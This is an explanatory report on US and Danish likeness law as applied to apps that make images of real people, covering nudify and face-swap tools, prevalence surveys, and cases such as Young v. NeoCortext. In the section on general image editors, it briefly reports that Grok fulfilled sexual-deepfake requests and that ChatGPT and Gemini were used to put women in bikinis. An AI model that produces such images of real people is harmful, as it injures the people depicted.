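# Likeness rights and consumer apps that generate images of real people

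## How the apps work and whose image is at stake

Likeness rights are people's legal claims over the use of their own face, body, voice and name. No single statute in the United States sets them out. A performer who wants to keep her face out of an advertisement relies on the right of publicity, a mostly state-law right to control the commercial use of one's likeness. People whose faces a company scans can sometimes sue under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). Newer statutes cover sexual images made with AI and digital replicas (realistic computer-generated likenesses or voices of identifiable people).

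The right of publicity developed when exploiting someone's face took a film crew or at least an advertising budget, but a phone app can now do it with one photograph. The person who uploads the photograph or types the request (the user) may be a stranger to the person in the picture (the depicted person), and the company that offers the app (the app maker) may not have built the model inside it. A nonconsensual synthetic image is a picture or video of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without the depicted person's agreement. A sexual deepfake is a nonconsensual synthetic image that shows the person nude or sexualised.

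*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) traces the word "deepfake" to a Reddit user of that name who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities stitched in. The tools of that period took technical skill and gave uneven results. By December 2025, users of the social network X were getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

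### Four kinds of app

An avatar app makes stylised portraits of its own user. The user uploads several selfies, often ten or more, and the app returns dozens of pictures of the same face as an astronaut, a Renaissance duke or a cartoon. The app starts with a general image model, which engineers have trained on a vast number of captioned pictures to turn descriptions into images. Because this model has no data on the particular user, the app trains a copy of it a little further on the selfies, which ties the face to a placeholder word. It then generates portraits from descriptions that include that word. Some newer apps skip the extra training and instead give the model a numerical summary of a single photograph.

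A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture or video. The user supplies a photograph of a face and picks a clip, often from the app's own library. The software locates the face in every frame of the clip, works out the position of the eyes, nose and mouth, and draws the new face over the old one. The original expression, lighting, body and movements stay the same. The result uses one real person's face and another's performance, and either person may have grounds to object.

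General image editors take a picture and a written instruction ("make the sky orange", "give him a beard") and return the edited picture. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok can all do this. Their makers built them to edit all kinds of pictures, so whether a use is abusive depends on the photograph a user chooses and the change they request. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by WIRED that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to replace women's clothes in photographs with bikinis. Abuse is a small share of requests to such tools, but the totals are large. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that Grok fulfilled a request for a sexual deepfake in about 3% of 50,041 public Grok image conversations on X.

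A nudify app is advertised or used to make clothed people appear nude. The user supplies one photograph, usually with no written instruction, and within minutes gets a picture that appears to show the same person undressed. The app invents the body, drawing on the nude pictures in its training data, and fits it to the person's face and pose. Ding and colleagues note that one undressing app from 2019 failed on pictures of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

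*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of what these services sell. The researchers collected site names from advocacy groups and "top nudify apps" articles until no new ones turned up. They found 24 websites, 20 of which were still online in July 2024. They then went through each as a customer would, from sign-up through features and prices to deleting the account. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such sites, so their results describe what the sites advertise, not how well the tools perform.

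Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised explicitly in undressing women. Only half said they expected users to have the depicted person's consent, and fewer asked users to confirm it. Half offered to depict the person in a sexual act. Five sold their highest-paying customers a programming interface, which lets other software call the service directly. Shutting down one site therefore does little for enforcement if several others use the same underlying service.

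The 20 sites are a sample of a larger trade. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) puts the number of nudifying programs at nearly 200. In October 2026, test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 such apps in the Apple and Google stores, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026). The four kinds of app also overlap, so what an app calls itself is a poor guide to what it does. One of the 20 sites also offered face swaps, and an editor that makes holiday photos sunnier becomes a nudify app in practice if its maker lets it undress people.

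### From photograph to shared image

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind sexual deepfakes into eleven categories, from training datasets to payment processors. Four steps are enough to show who can stop an abusive image, and when.

| Step | Protections that act there |
|---|---|
| Someone obtains a photograph of the depicted person | Hardly any in law; mostly the caution of whoever posts pictures |
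| An app maker offers a tool | Right of publicity, where the app trades on a person's likeness; legal action against the toolmaker; app-store and advertising rules |
| A user generates the image | Safeguards (technical measures in a model or app that prevent a harmful image); BIPA, where the app scans the face; those state laws that punish making a sexual deepfake |
| Someone shares the image | Laws against sharing sexual deepfakes; digital-replica statutes; removal by platforms and search engines |

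Getting the photograph is the easiest step and the least regulated. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made explicit fakes of more than 30 female classmates, and Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that they took the faces from ordinary social-media photographs. Australia's online-safety regulator received over 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from schools' own websites and social-media pages, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026). Telling people to post less helps only those who can choose whether their pictures are online. Members of parliament cannot, and Shultz (2026) points out in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that one official portrait is enough to make a fake.

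The steps are not always separate. When a user asks Grok for a picture in a public thread on X, the same company offers the tool, generates the image and publishes it. A user may also make a sexual deepfake with downloaded software and never post it, which leaves nothing for a platform to take down. Shultz also found pages he calls gateways, which pair a politician's biography and ordinary photographs with a direct link to a nudify app. These pages host no sexual images, so a law that orders platforms to remove intimate images does not cover them.

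### Three people

A face-swap app might choose clips of a performer who danced in a television contest, add them to its library, and charge users to see their own faces on her body. The company can do this without ever having dealt with her.

A man who uploads fifteen selfies to an avatar app and gets back a set of portraits is both the user and the person depicted. He may be happy with the pictures but troubled that the company's servers still hold his selfies, measurements of his face and perhaps a model that can draw him in any situation.

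The remaining case involves a private person, a woman with an ordinary job and a social media account. A former classmate saves one of her photographs, runs it through a nudify app and sends the result to a group chat. She learns of it weeks later from a friend and does not know which app the classmate used.

The law treats these people differently mainly because only the man with the selfies gave any consent. By accepting the avatar app's terms, he licensed the company to process his pictures, and he may also have agreed to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. His case then depends on how much he agreed to, for example whether accepting the terms counts as the written consent that BIPA requires before a company scans a face. The performer and the private person agreed to nothing, so the app's terms ordinarily do not bind them, and the classmate cannot consent for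 the woman in the photograph. Some nudify sites made users promise that they had permission. That promise to the company may help it shift the blame to the user, but it does not replace the consent of the person in the picture.

Being outside the contract also has disadvantages. The depicted person has no account, receipt or record of what the app did, and often doesn't know that an image exists. The available claims depend on what the image was for. The performer's clips bring in subscribers, which is the sort of commercial use the right of publicity addresses. The classmate sold nothing, so that right gives the private person little against him, and she has to rely on laws on sexual deepfakes and on getting the images removed. A rule that protects "users" of AI apps would help the avatar app's user, who is a potential claimant, but not her, because in her case the user is the wrongdoer.

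### How common sexual deepfakes are, and whom they depict

The usual baseline is a YouGov survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which Umbach and colleagues ran in May and June 2023. In it, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them, and 1.8% admitted doing one of these things to somebody else. Australia had the highest victimisation rate, at 3.7%. Only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography at the time.

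The newest adult figure is about three times as high, but it comes from a broader question. In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, a team led by RMIT University in Melbourne found that 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). In 2023 the researchers counted only altered videos that respondents identified as deepfakes, which excluded still pictures, the main product of nudify apps. The newer survey covers intimate images that someone created or altered with AI, shared or threatened to release. In Australia, which was in both surveys, the figure rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Some of that rise is probably real, but the two questions are too different to show how much.

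Both surveys can count only what respondents know about. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) gives this as one reason why such rates may be too low. In its own survey of all kinds of image-based abuse, almost a quarter of respondents had experienced at least one. Threats to share intimate images were the most common kind, and the creation of digitally altered ones was the least common.

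Survey results seem to conflict with evidence from the tools and public websites about who is targeted. In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men reported being targeted, compared with 3.8% of women. In 2023, men also reported having images made of them or receiving threats at about twice the rate of women, though the difference for sharing was not statistically significant. Evidence from the tools and public websites instead points mainly to women. Nudify sites specialise in images of women, and Shultz's audit of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or one woman in fourteen and about one man in five hundred.

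Part of the explanation may be that these are different kinds of abuse. Public sites cater to viewers who want sexual images of well-known women, while private abuse happens between people who know each other. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,231 adults in the same three countries as RMIT's. In that survey, 3.2% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes, most often of a current or former sexual partner. Those who had shared such images named men (56%) more often than women (41%) as the people in them, so the men's answers in the RMIT survey are unlikely to be just a result of how people report abuse. The most common reason for sharing was fun, although 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Women in the RMIT survey reported worse effects than men, including fear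 for their safety.

Figures for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, and 8% (11% of boys and 4% of girls) said they had made AI-generated sexual content, a category that includes pictures of fictional characters. Among those who had seen such content, 11% had seen some that showed them, and a few of those had made the pictures themselves. That 11% is roughly 5% of the whole sample, which is close to the 6% of American teenagers who told the child-protection nonprofit Thorn that they had been targets, according to Indicator's *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, a library of research summaries.

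Chad Steel of George Mason University surveyed 557 teenagers of the same ages and found that 55.3% had created at least one "nudified" image, The Jerusalem Post reported. Steel's team describes a shift from sexting to fabrication, so part of that total may be teenagers who made pictures of themselves. Even so, differences in wording alone probably don't explain the gap between 8% and 55%. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from a larger sample and agrees better with Thorn's.

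Sexual deepfakes can harm the people in them even when viewers know the images are fake. Ding and Suresh point out that many carry a watermark or a label saying they are fake, and that the people in them still suffer damage to their health, reputation and relationships. Almost 87% of those who reported abuse in the RMIT survey named at least one such effect. Indicator notes that 55% of British teenagers surveyed by the nonprofit Internet Matters thought a deepfake nude would be worse than a real one; a 16-year-old girl explained that she would at least have chosen to be filmed for the real one. Fear of deepfakes extends beyond those who have been targets. Two-thirds of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake, and of these, 30% had made their accounts private and 9% had deleted accounts.

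## Suing an app under the right of publicity

Kyland Young, a former contestant on the American reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company behind Reface in April 2023 because the app let users put their own faces on his body. A federal appeals court allowed his claim to go ahead in December 2024, which makes *Young v. NeoCortext* the leading American case on face-swap apps and the right of publicity. A private person whose classmate ran her photograph through a nudify app would have a much harder time with the same claim, in large part because courts developed the right of publicity to decide who may profit from a person's face.

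### From privacy to publicity

American law first treated the use of someone's face as an injury to privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had put on its posters without asking her. She said the shock had confined her to bed and that she needed a physician. The lawyers Rosenthal and Werbin describe how, after a *New York Times* editorial and a public outcry, the state legislature passed a short privacy statute in 1903 that is still the core of New York's law. The statute covered ordinary people like Roberson as well as famous ones.

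Privacy law suited celebrities badly. A baseball player who poses for photographers all season can hardly complain that strangers see his face, but he minds when someone else makes money from it. *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953) was a dispute between two gum companies over baseball cards. Haelan had bought exclusive permission to use players' photographs, and Topps used photographs of the same players anyway. Topps argued that the players had only a personal right to be left alone, which they could not pass on to a company. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It held that people also have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, which it called the right of publicity, and that they can grant this right to others.

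Hugo Zacchini earned his living as a human cannonball, and an Ohio television station showed his entire fifteen-second act on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not excuse the station from liability. App makers who face publicity claims often raise free speech as a defense too, and *Zacchini* is one reason that defense does not automatically succeed.

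A plaintiff's chances still depend a good deal on which state's law applies.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

In California, a plaintiff can sue under a statute, under common law (which judges developed), or both. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, applies to anyone who, without prior consent, knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on or in products, or for advertising or selling. For a child, a parent or guardian must consent.

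According to The Fashion Law, a legal news site, Judge Wesley Hsu, who handled Young's case in the trial court, listed five things a plaintiff must show: (1) the defendant knowingly used the plaintiff's identity, (2) the defendant appropriated the plaintiff's name or likeness to its own advantage, (3) the use was directly connected with a commercial purpose, (4) the plaintiff did not consent, and (5) the plaintiff was injured as a result.

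The common-law right is in some ways broader than section 3344. Its elements include a use to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", according to *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), a California appeals court decision quoted by the legal-research service Alexi. Plaintiffs need not show that the defendant knew whose identity it was using. They can also sue over things that only call them to mind. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), an advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a game-show letter board. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, held that the robot was not Vanna White's "likeness" under section 3344 but let her common-law claim continue. An image model could raise the same question if it produces an unmistakable stand-in for someone without copying any one photograph.

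Section 3344 has exceptions for news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. For photographs, it also requires that a viewer be able to tell with the naked eye that the person shown is the person complaining. Face-swap apps make that requirement harder to meet because they remove the person's face. The Ninth Circuit did not discuss this point in Young's case, and Young had a good answer to it anyway, since he alleged that Reface filed the clips under his name and that they showed him in well-known scenes. A background dancer who is not named in the app's library might lose on this point alone.

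New York's right of publicity is purely statutory, with no separate common-law right, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*. The current statute, in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, covers the use of a person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within the state for advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. Section 50, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Right of privacy*, makes the same conduct a misdemeanor. For AI apps, the two main differences from California's statute are that New York requires written consent and that a plaintiff can win without proving knowledge.

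| | California, section 3344 | California, common law | New York, section 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that counts | On or in products, or for advertising or selling | To the defendant's advantage, commercial or not | For advertising or trade, within New York |
| Must the defendant have known? | Yes | No | Only for exemplary damages, which punish the defendant |
| Consent that defeats the claim | Prior consent | Consent | Prior written consent |
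| Minimum award | $750 | None | None |
| Legal fees | The loser pays the winner's | Each side normally pays its own | Each side normally pays its own |

### What a successful plaintiff recovers

Under section 3344, a successful plaintiff gets $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use not already counted in the damages. To prove those profits, the plaintiff has to show only the gross revenue from the use, and the defendant has to prove its own expenses. A court may add punitive damages. For a film star, actual damages usually mean the fee an advertiser would have paid. The $750 minimum matters most to people whose likeness has no market value.

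California's $750 minimum applies once per person, even if an app has used that person's likeness many times. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a man's name on more than 14,000 certificates, and he asked for $750 for each. A California appeals court allowed him $750 in total. Because the minimum grows only with the number of plaintiffs, lawyers bring these cases as class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A class of 5,000 Californians could claim at least $3.75 million.

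The winning side recovers its legal fees, even if it is the app maker. A person who sues for $750 on an untested theory therefore risks having to pay the app maker's legal fees.

Since January 2026, a defendant ordered by a California court to take down someone's likeness has had to do so within two business days of receiving the order, unless the order sets another time. Newspapers, broadcasters, billboard owners and other media that carry an unlawful advertisement are liable only if they knew that the use was unauthorised.

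### Young v. NeoCortext

Reface's maker, NeoCortext, is a Ukrainian company, according to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI. The app came with a library of pictures and clips from television shows, films and other short videos, which users could search for particular people. Young alleged that he was in the library. A user could find him, add a selfie and get a *Big Brother* scene in which Young's body moved about the house with the user's face on it. According to JD Supra's *Ex-Reality Star Sues To Protect His Likeness Against AI*, the complaint also covered publicity shots from the show.

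The app had a free version and a paid one. Clips from the free version carried a watermark, "made with reface app", which users could remove only by buying a subscription. Young's claim depends on this arrangement. Anyone who saw a posted free clip also saw Reface's name, and the user who made it had a reason to subscribe. Young argues that the free clips were therefore advertisements for the subscription, and that his likeness was in them. He sued under section 3344 on behalf of all Californians whose likeness the app displayed.

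NeoCortext responded in May 2023 with a motion to dismiss and a motion under California's anti-SLAPP statute. The statute lets defendants seek early dismissal of "strategic lawsuits against public participation," which are suits brought to silence critics. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show a probability of winning.

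Judge Hsu accepted that Reface gave its users a tool for expression and that realistic face-altering technology was a matter of wide public interest, and Young did not dispute this. The Ninth Circuit assumed the point without deciding it, so the appeal depended on Young's probability of winning. On this kind of motion, the court assessed that probability under the ordinary test for dismissal. It took Young's factual allegations as true and considered whether they amounted to a plausible claim, without requiring either side to prove anything.

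NeoCortext's main objection to the claim itself was that it had not "knowingly" used Young. A library of thousands of people can include someone no one at the company has thought about. Judge Hsu found no support for reading the word so strictly. The Ninth Circuit's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) left the meaning of "knowingly" open. The judges reasoned that even if the company had to know it was using Young in particular, that knowledge could reasonably be inferred because users could search the library by person and Young was in it.

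The anti-SLAPP motion also delayed the case. Ninth Circuit precedent allowed a defendant who lost such a motion to appeal immediately. NeoCortext appealed three days after Judge Hsu's ruling, the parties agreed to pause the lawsuit, and the appeal took fifteen months. Judge Roopali Desai agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticise the precedent because it gives defendants two appeals on the same questions and stalls cases. The federal appeals courts in New York and Denver do not allow these early appeals.

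### Why copyright and free speech did not end the case

Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act blocks, or preempts, state-law claims that are really copyright claims. The broadcaster, not Young, would normally own the copyright in *Big Brother* footage, so if his complaint was that Reface had copied and altered the footage, the claim belonged to someone else.

In the Ninth Circuit, federal copyright law blocks a right of publicity claim if the claim concerns the kind of thing that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to a copyright owner's rights. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), surfers sued a clothing company for using an old photograph of them in its catalogue. Their claim survived because they objected to the commercial use of their identities. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), former college basketball players sued a company that sold copies of photographs of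 their games. They lost because selling the photographs themselves is a copyright matter.

The Ninth Circuit treated Young's claim like the surfers' because of the watermark. The stamped clips plausibly worked as advertisements for the subscription, so his complaint was about the misuse of his likeness and not about who may distribute a television clip. Judge Hsu had reasoned more broadly that Reface used Young's likeness on merchandise whenever it let a user create a product containing his image. Under that reasoning, an app without a watermark would be liable too. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, an app that delivered unstamped clips to paying subscribers could argue that it resembled the company selling basketball photographs. That argument might fail, since altering a person's body is not the same as selling an old picture, but a plaintiff has a stronger claim against an app that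 uses free clips to advertise a paid version.

NeoCortext's other defence was transformative use, which California's Supreme Court created in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001) to reconcile the right of publicity with free speech. Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawings on prints and T-shirts. The court held that the defence protects works that use a celebrity's likeness as one of the raw materials for something new, but not works in which the likeness is "the very sum and substance". Saderup lost because his drawings were accurate portraits.

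The Ninth Circuit applied this test to computer-generated people in 2013, in a case best known as *Keller v. Electronic Arts*. Sam Keller had been a college quarterback, and the company's football game showed a player with his physical characteristics playing college football, which was what Keller was known for. The court refused to treat the game as transformative at that stage of the case, although users could alter the players' looks.

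NeoCortext argued that its app was different because its whole purpose was transformation and Young's face did not appear in the finished clip. Judge Hsu answered that only the face had changed, and that the body, the setting and the role that had made Young known remained. He compared the swap with the greeting card in *Hilton v. Hallmark Cards*, an earlier Ninth Circuit case. The card set a photograph of Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body. The Ninth Circuit relied on *Keller* and agreed that a jury could reasonably find the clips not transformative.

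The defence was rejected only as a way of ending the case early, so NeoCortext may still persuade a jury. Defendants sometimes win on it. In *Ross v. Roberts*, a rapper had taken the name of a convicted drug trafficker, "Freeway" Ricky Ross, and a California court held that he had built a new artistic persona out of it. The defence is also stronger when an app changes more of the original image. A face-swap app keeps the original scene, which helped Young. A general image model can put the same man on the moon or in a Flemish painting, which makes the comparison with *Keller* much weaker. NeoCortext also tried to raise a separate First Amendment defence on appeal, but the Ninth Circuit declined to consider it because the company had not properly raised it before Judge Hsu, so that question is also undecided.

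The ruling is an unpublished memorandum, so it does not bind other courts, though lawyers can cite it as an example of how three appeals judges saw the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported that the lawsuit would return to the trial court. As of September 2026, The Fashion Law's filing list had no entries after the pause of September 2023, and the coverage on Law360's *Kyland Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2023) stopped the same month. Neither page includes the December 2024 ruling, so they are weak evidence that nothing else has happened. The last known decision concerned whether Young's allegations were plausible. There is no known finding that Reface broke the law, ruling on whether Young may represent a class, or settlement.

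### A generated face in an advertisement

A plaintiff has an easier case when a company puts a generated face in its own advertisement. On 17 November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, the maker of a sports-betting research app called Bron, in federal court in Manhattan. He also sued the company's two founders (Tupikova, *LeBron James Sues Bron Betting App Over AI Likeness Ad*, 2026). The suit combines publicity and trademark claims because James objects to both the advertisement and the app's name, which is one of his nicknames (CBS News, *LeBron James sues makers of AI sports-betting app*, 2026).

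The advertisement showed a generated figure sitting in a locker room and scrolling through bets on NBA players in the app. Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026) reports allegations by James's lawyers that the figure had his tattoos and voice and wore his number 23 jersey with "Bron" on it, and that reposts helped the advertisement reach about a million views. NBA rules forbid players to bet on the league's games, so James says the advertisement falsely suggested misconduct as well as an endorsement.

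Young needed the watermark to connect his likeness with a sale, and the searchable library to show that NeoCortext knew about him. James needs neither if, as he alleges, PlayVision chose the face, the jersey and the nickname to sell subscriptions. The copyright defence has little basis, since the figure was generated and James is objecting to an advertisement. A transformative-use defence also looks weak, because the image is a realistic depiction of LeBron James in a locker room.

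Market-value damages also suit a plaintiff like James, whose lawyers say that he generally commands tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement and has an exclusive agreement with Polymarket, a prediction market. He is seeking the fair market value of the use, the money the company earned from it, punitive damages and an order against using his name. The punitive damages matter because the complaint accuses the founders of courting controversy because they believed the publicity would be worth more than the legal cost. James's lawyers had sent a cease-and-desist letter on 5 November. PlayVision then removed the advertisement from its accounts and promised to rename the app, but other people's reposts stayed online, and the name had not changed when he sued. It was not clear that week whether the company would contest the case.

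An earlier dispute shows why it is easier to sue an advertiser than the maker of a generator. In 2025 James's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter to the makers of an AI tool and Discord community that let people create videos of basketball stars, including a pregnant James. 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company* called it one of the first known threats of this kind by a major celebrity. The tool's users chose what to make, and a pregnant James is far from the role for which he is known, which is what the court looked to in *Keller*.

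Most people who sell their likeness are far less famous than James, and those who sue often have a contract with the company. Molly Tranchin, a Dallas influencer with 400,000 followers, sued the underwear brand EBY in June 2026 (Casady, 2026, *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post*). She had agreed to be its brand ambassador and had supplied promotional material (Weld, 2026, *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*). She alleges that EBY posted an altered video in which her breasts showed through a sheer bra. Her contract allowed the brand to post directly through her Instagram account, so her followers saw the video as if she had published it herself.

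The hard question for Tranchin is how far her consent extended. She agreed to appear in EBY's advertising, and the company may say that her agreement allowed editing. She says she neither made nor approved this image. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) lists her other claims, including breach of contract, defamation, copyright infringement and a claim under California's statute on sexual deepfakes. A publicity claim alone would compensate her for an unpaid advertisement, but she says the nudity humiliated her.

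The fashion model Francheska Pujols raised the same issue, without the nudity, when she sued the retailer Rainbow USA in a New York state court over synthetic images, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026). Rainbow had a licence to use specified photographs and videos of her, and she alleges that it exceeded the licence by using AI to make others. New York requires written consent, which helps her because Rainbow has to show that the licence permits the new images. Brands that want to alter a model's pictures with AI would be wise to write that permission into the contract, and models would be wise to look for it before they sign.

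### The private person

The California and New York statutes protect "any person", so a plaintiff there does not have to be famous. Some other states are stricter. Pennsylvania and Ohio, for example, protect a likeness only if it has commercial value. Lagoswriter's *Student sues matchmaking app for allegedly stealing her likeness for an ad* (2026), a reposted news story, reports that a university student in Knoxville, Tennessee, is suing over an advertisement for the dating app Meete. She learned of it from a man in her dormitory. The advertisement showed her face while a voice offered viewers a "friend with benefits", and she alleges that the company aimed it at men in the area, including in her own building. She is suing under Tennessee's publicity statute, among other laws, and wants $750,000 in compensation. The blog is a weak source for these details, but her claim is a conventional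 one, that a company used her face to sell something, as the flour company had used Roberson's.

The woman whose classmate used a nudify app has no such advertisement to cite. Neither section 3344 nor New York's section 51 applies to the classmate, because he sold nothing. California's common-law right could conceivably apply, because the defendant's advantage may be commercial "or otherwise". A lawyer could argue that the classmate gained status in the group chat, though judges may well find that far-fetched.

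The company that runs the nudify app is a better defendant. It sold the classmate a picture of her, and section 3344 covers likenesses "on or in products" as well as in advertising. That argument is close to Judge Hsu's view that an app uses a likeness on merchandise when it lets a user create a product containing it. If the site gave away a watermarked or blurred sample and charged for a clean copy, her case would look even more like Young's.

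In a related case, voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated speech, for cloning their voices. In 2025, a New York court dismissed most of their federal claims but let the claims under sections 50 and 51 continue, and it thought New York's newer digital-replica provision might also apply, according to the law firm Fredrikson (2025). The voice clones were themselves the product, and the actors didn't need to be famous for these claims to continue.

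Plaintiffs in an Illinois dispute extended the sample-and-upgrade theory to people with no public profile. A company that sells personal data let customers see real people's details during seven-day free trials, and the plaintiffs argued that this violated the state's publicity statute by using those people to market paid subscriptions. The company settled, so no judge had to decide whether the theory was right. It agreed to keep Illinois class members' details out of its free trials, according to Mealey's *Final Approval Granted For Injunctive Settlement In PII Free Trial Case* (2026). The two lead plaintiffs received $2,500 each, and their lawyers received $492,500 in fees and costs.

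Knowledge is the weak point in a claim against a nudify app. Reface had put Young in its library and let people look him up. A nudify app gets only a photograph, often with no name attached, and nobody at the company knows who the woman in it is. Her claim under section 3344 probably fails if "knowingly" means knowing that one is using this particular plaintiff's likeness. If it means only knowing that one is using some real person's likeness, a site that invites customers to upload photographs of women and undress them plainly meets the requirement. The Ninth Circuit did not have to choose between these readings in Young's case, but the choice matters more to private people than anything else in it. Until a court decides, California's common-law right and New York's statute look more promising because they do not depend on knowledge. In either state the company will reply that the user was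 the one who used her face, and it may invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

The company can also argue that her face has no market value and attracted no customers. The best answer is *Fraley v. Facebook*. Facebook had shown users' names and profile pictures to their friends beside advertisements for things the users had "liked". In 2011 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the users' claims, reasoning that an ordinary person's endorsement has value among the people who know that person. Facebook later settled for $20 million, about $15 for each person who claimed. The same reasoning applies to a nudify app, because the classmate paid solely for a picture of this woman, even though strangers would not have.

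Even with a good claim, she may not find it worthwhile to sue alone. She would first have to find out which app the classmate used, and its operator may be abroad or anonymous. If she won under section 3344 without proving greater damages or any profits, she would receive $750 and her legal fees. If she lost, she could owe the company's fees. The two-day removal order might matter more to her than the money, but under this statute she can get one only against a defendant whose use was commercial, and the harmful copy is in her classmate's group chat.

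## New laws on digital replicas

Digital-replica laws drop the commercial-use requirement that hindered the woman whose classmate used a nudify app. They let anyone, famous or not, sue someone who shares a realistic computer-made likeness of them without permission. Some also allow claims against the company that supplied the tool or the platform that left the image up. Several American states have such laws. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, cleared a Senate committee in June 2026 and then stalled.

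### Tennessee, Illinois, California and Denmark

The best-known state law is Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), passed in 2024. It amended the state's publicity statute, which protected names, photographs and likenesses against use in advertising and selling. Since July 2024 the statute has also protected voices and allowed two new kinds of lawsuit. One is against anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, even if no advertising is involved. The other is against anyone who supplies software or another tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's likeness or voice without permission.

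The rule on tools clearly covers a program that sings in one country star's voice, but it is a poor fit for a nudify app. The app will undress whoever is in the photograph, so its operator can argue that it isn't aimed at any particular person. A plaintiff could answer that users select a particular woman with every upload, but the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

An amendment to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act, in effect since January 2025, lets people there sue anyone who knowingly distributes a sound recording or audiovisual work containing an unauthorised digital replica of them, and anyone who materially helps after learning of the violation. "Audiovisual work" ordinarily means moving pictures, so the still images that nudify apps produce may not be covered. California's newest statute on replicas, in force since the same month, covers only dead personalities whose likeness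 had commercial value when they died. Their heirs can claim at least $10,000 from anyone who puts an unauthorised replica in a film or recording.

Denmark's government chose copyright law for the same purpose. In June 2025 it announced, with broad support in parliament, a plan to amend the Copyright Act so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice. Parody and satire would stay lawful, and protection would last until 50 years after death. The government planned to bring the change into force on 31 March 2026. Anyone hoping to use the right can check the current text of the Copyright Act to see whether that happened.

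### What the NO FAKES Act would do

Congress has not passed the NO FAKES Act of 2026. It is the fourth version of the proposal, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The details below come from the text that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate on 24 June, printed in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

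The right would belong to every human being, living or dead. After death it would pass to heirs for ten years, and they could renew it in five-year terms, up to 70 years, if they kept using the likeness publicly. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Either the person did not actually appear in the work, or the work materially alters the fundamental character of a real appearance.

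An image of a real woman's face on a nude body easily meets this definition. An avatar app's cartoon portraits do not, because they are not realistic. The definition is less certain to cover a performer in a face-swap app's library, because viewers would have to readily identify her from her body and the scene alone.

The bill makes people liable only for sharing a replica with the public, so a classmate who made a sexual deepfake and kept it on his phone would not be liable. It is unclear whether a group chat counts as "the public", and that could decide the case of the woman in the earlier example. A person who shares a replica is liable only if they know that the depicted person did not authorise it, or deliberately avoid finding out.

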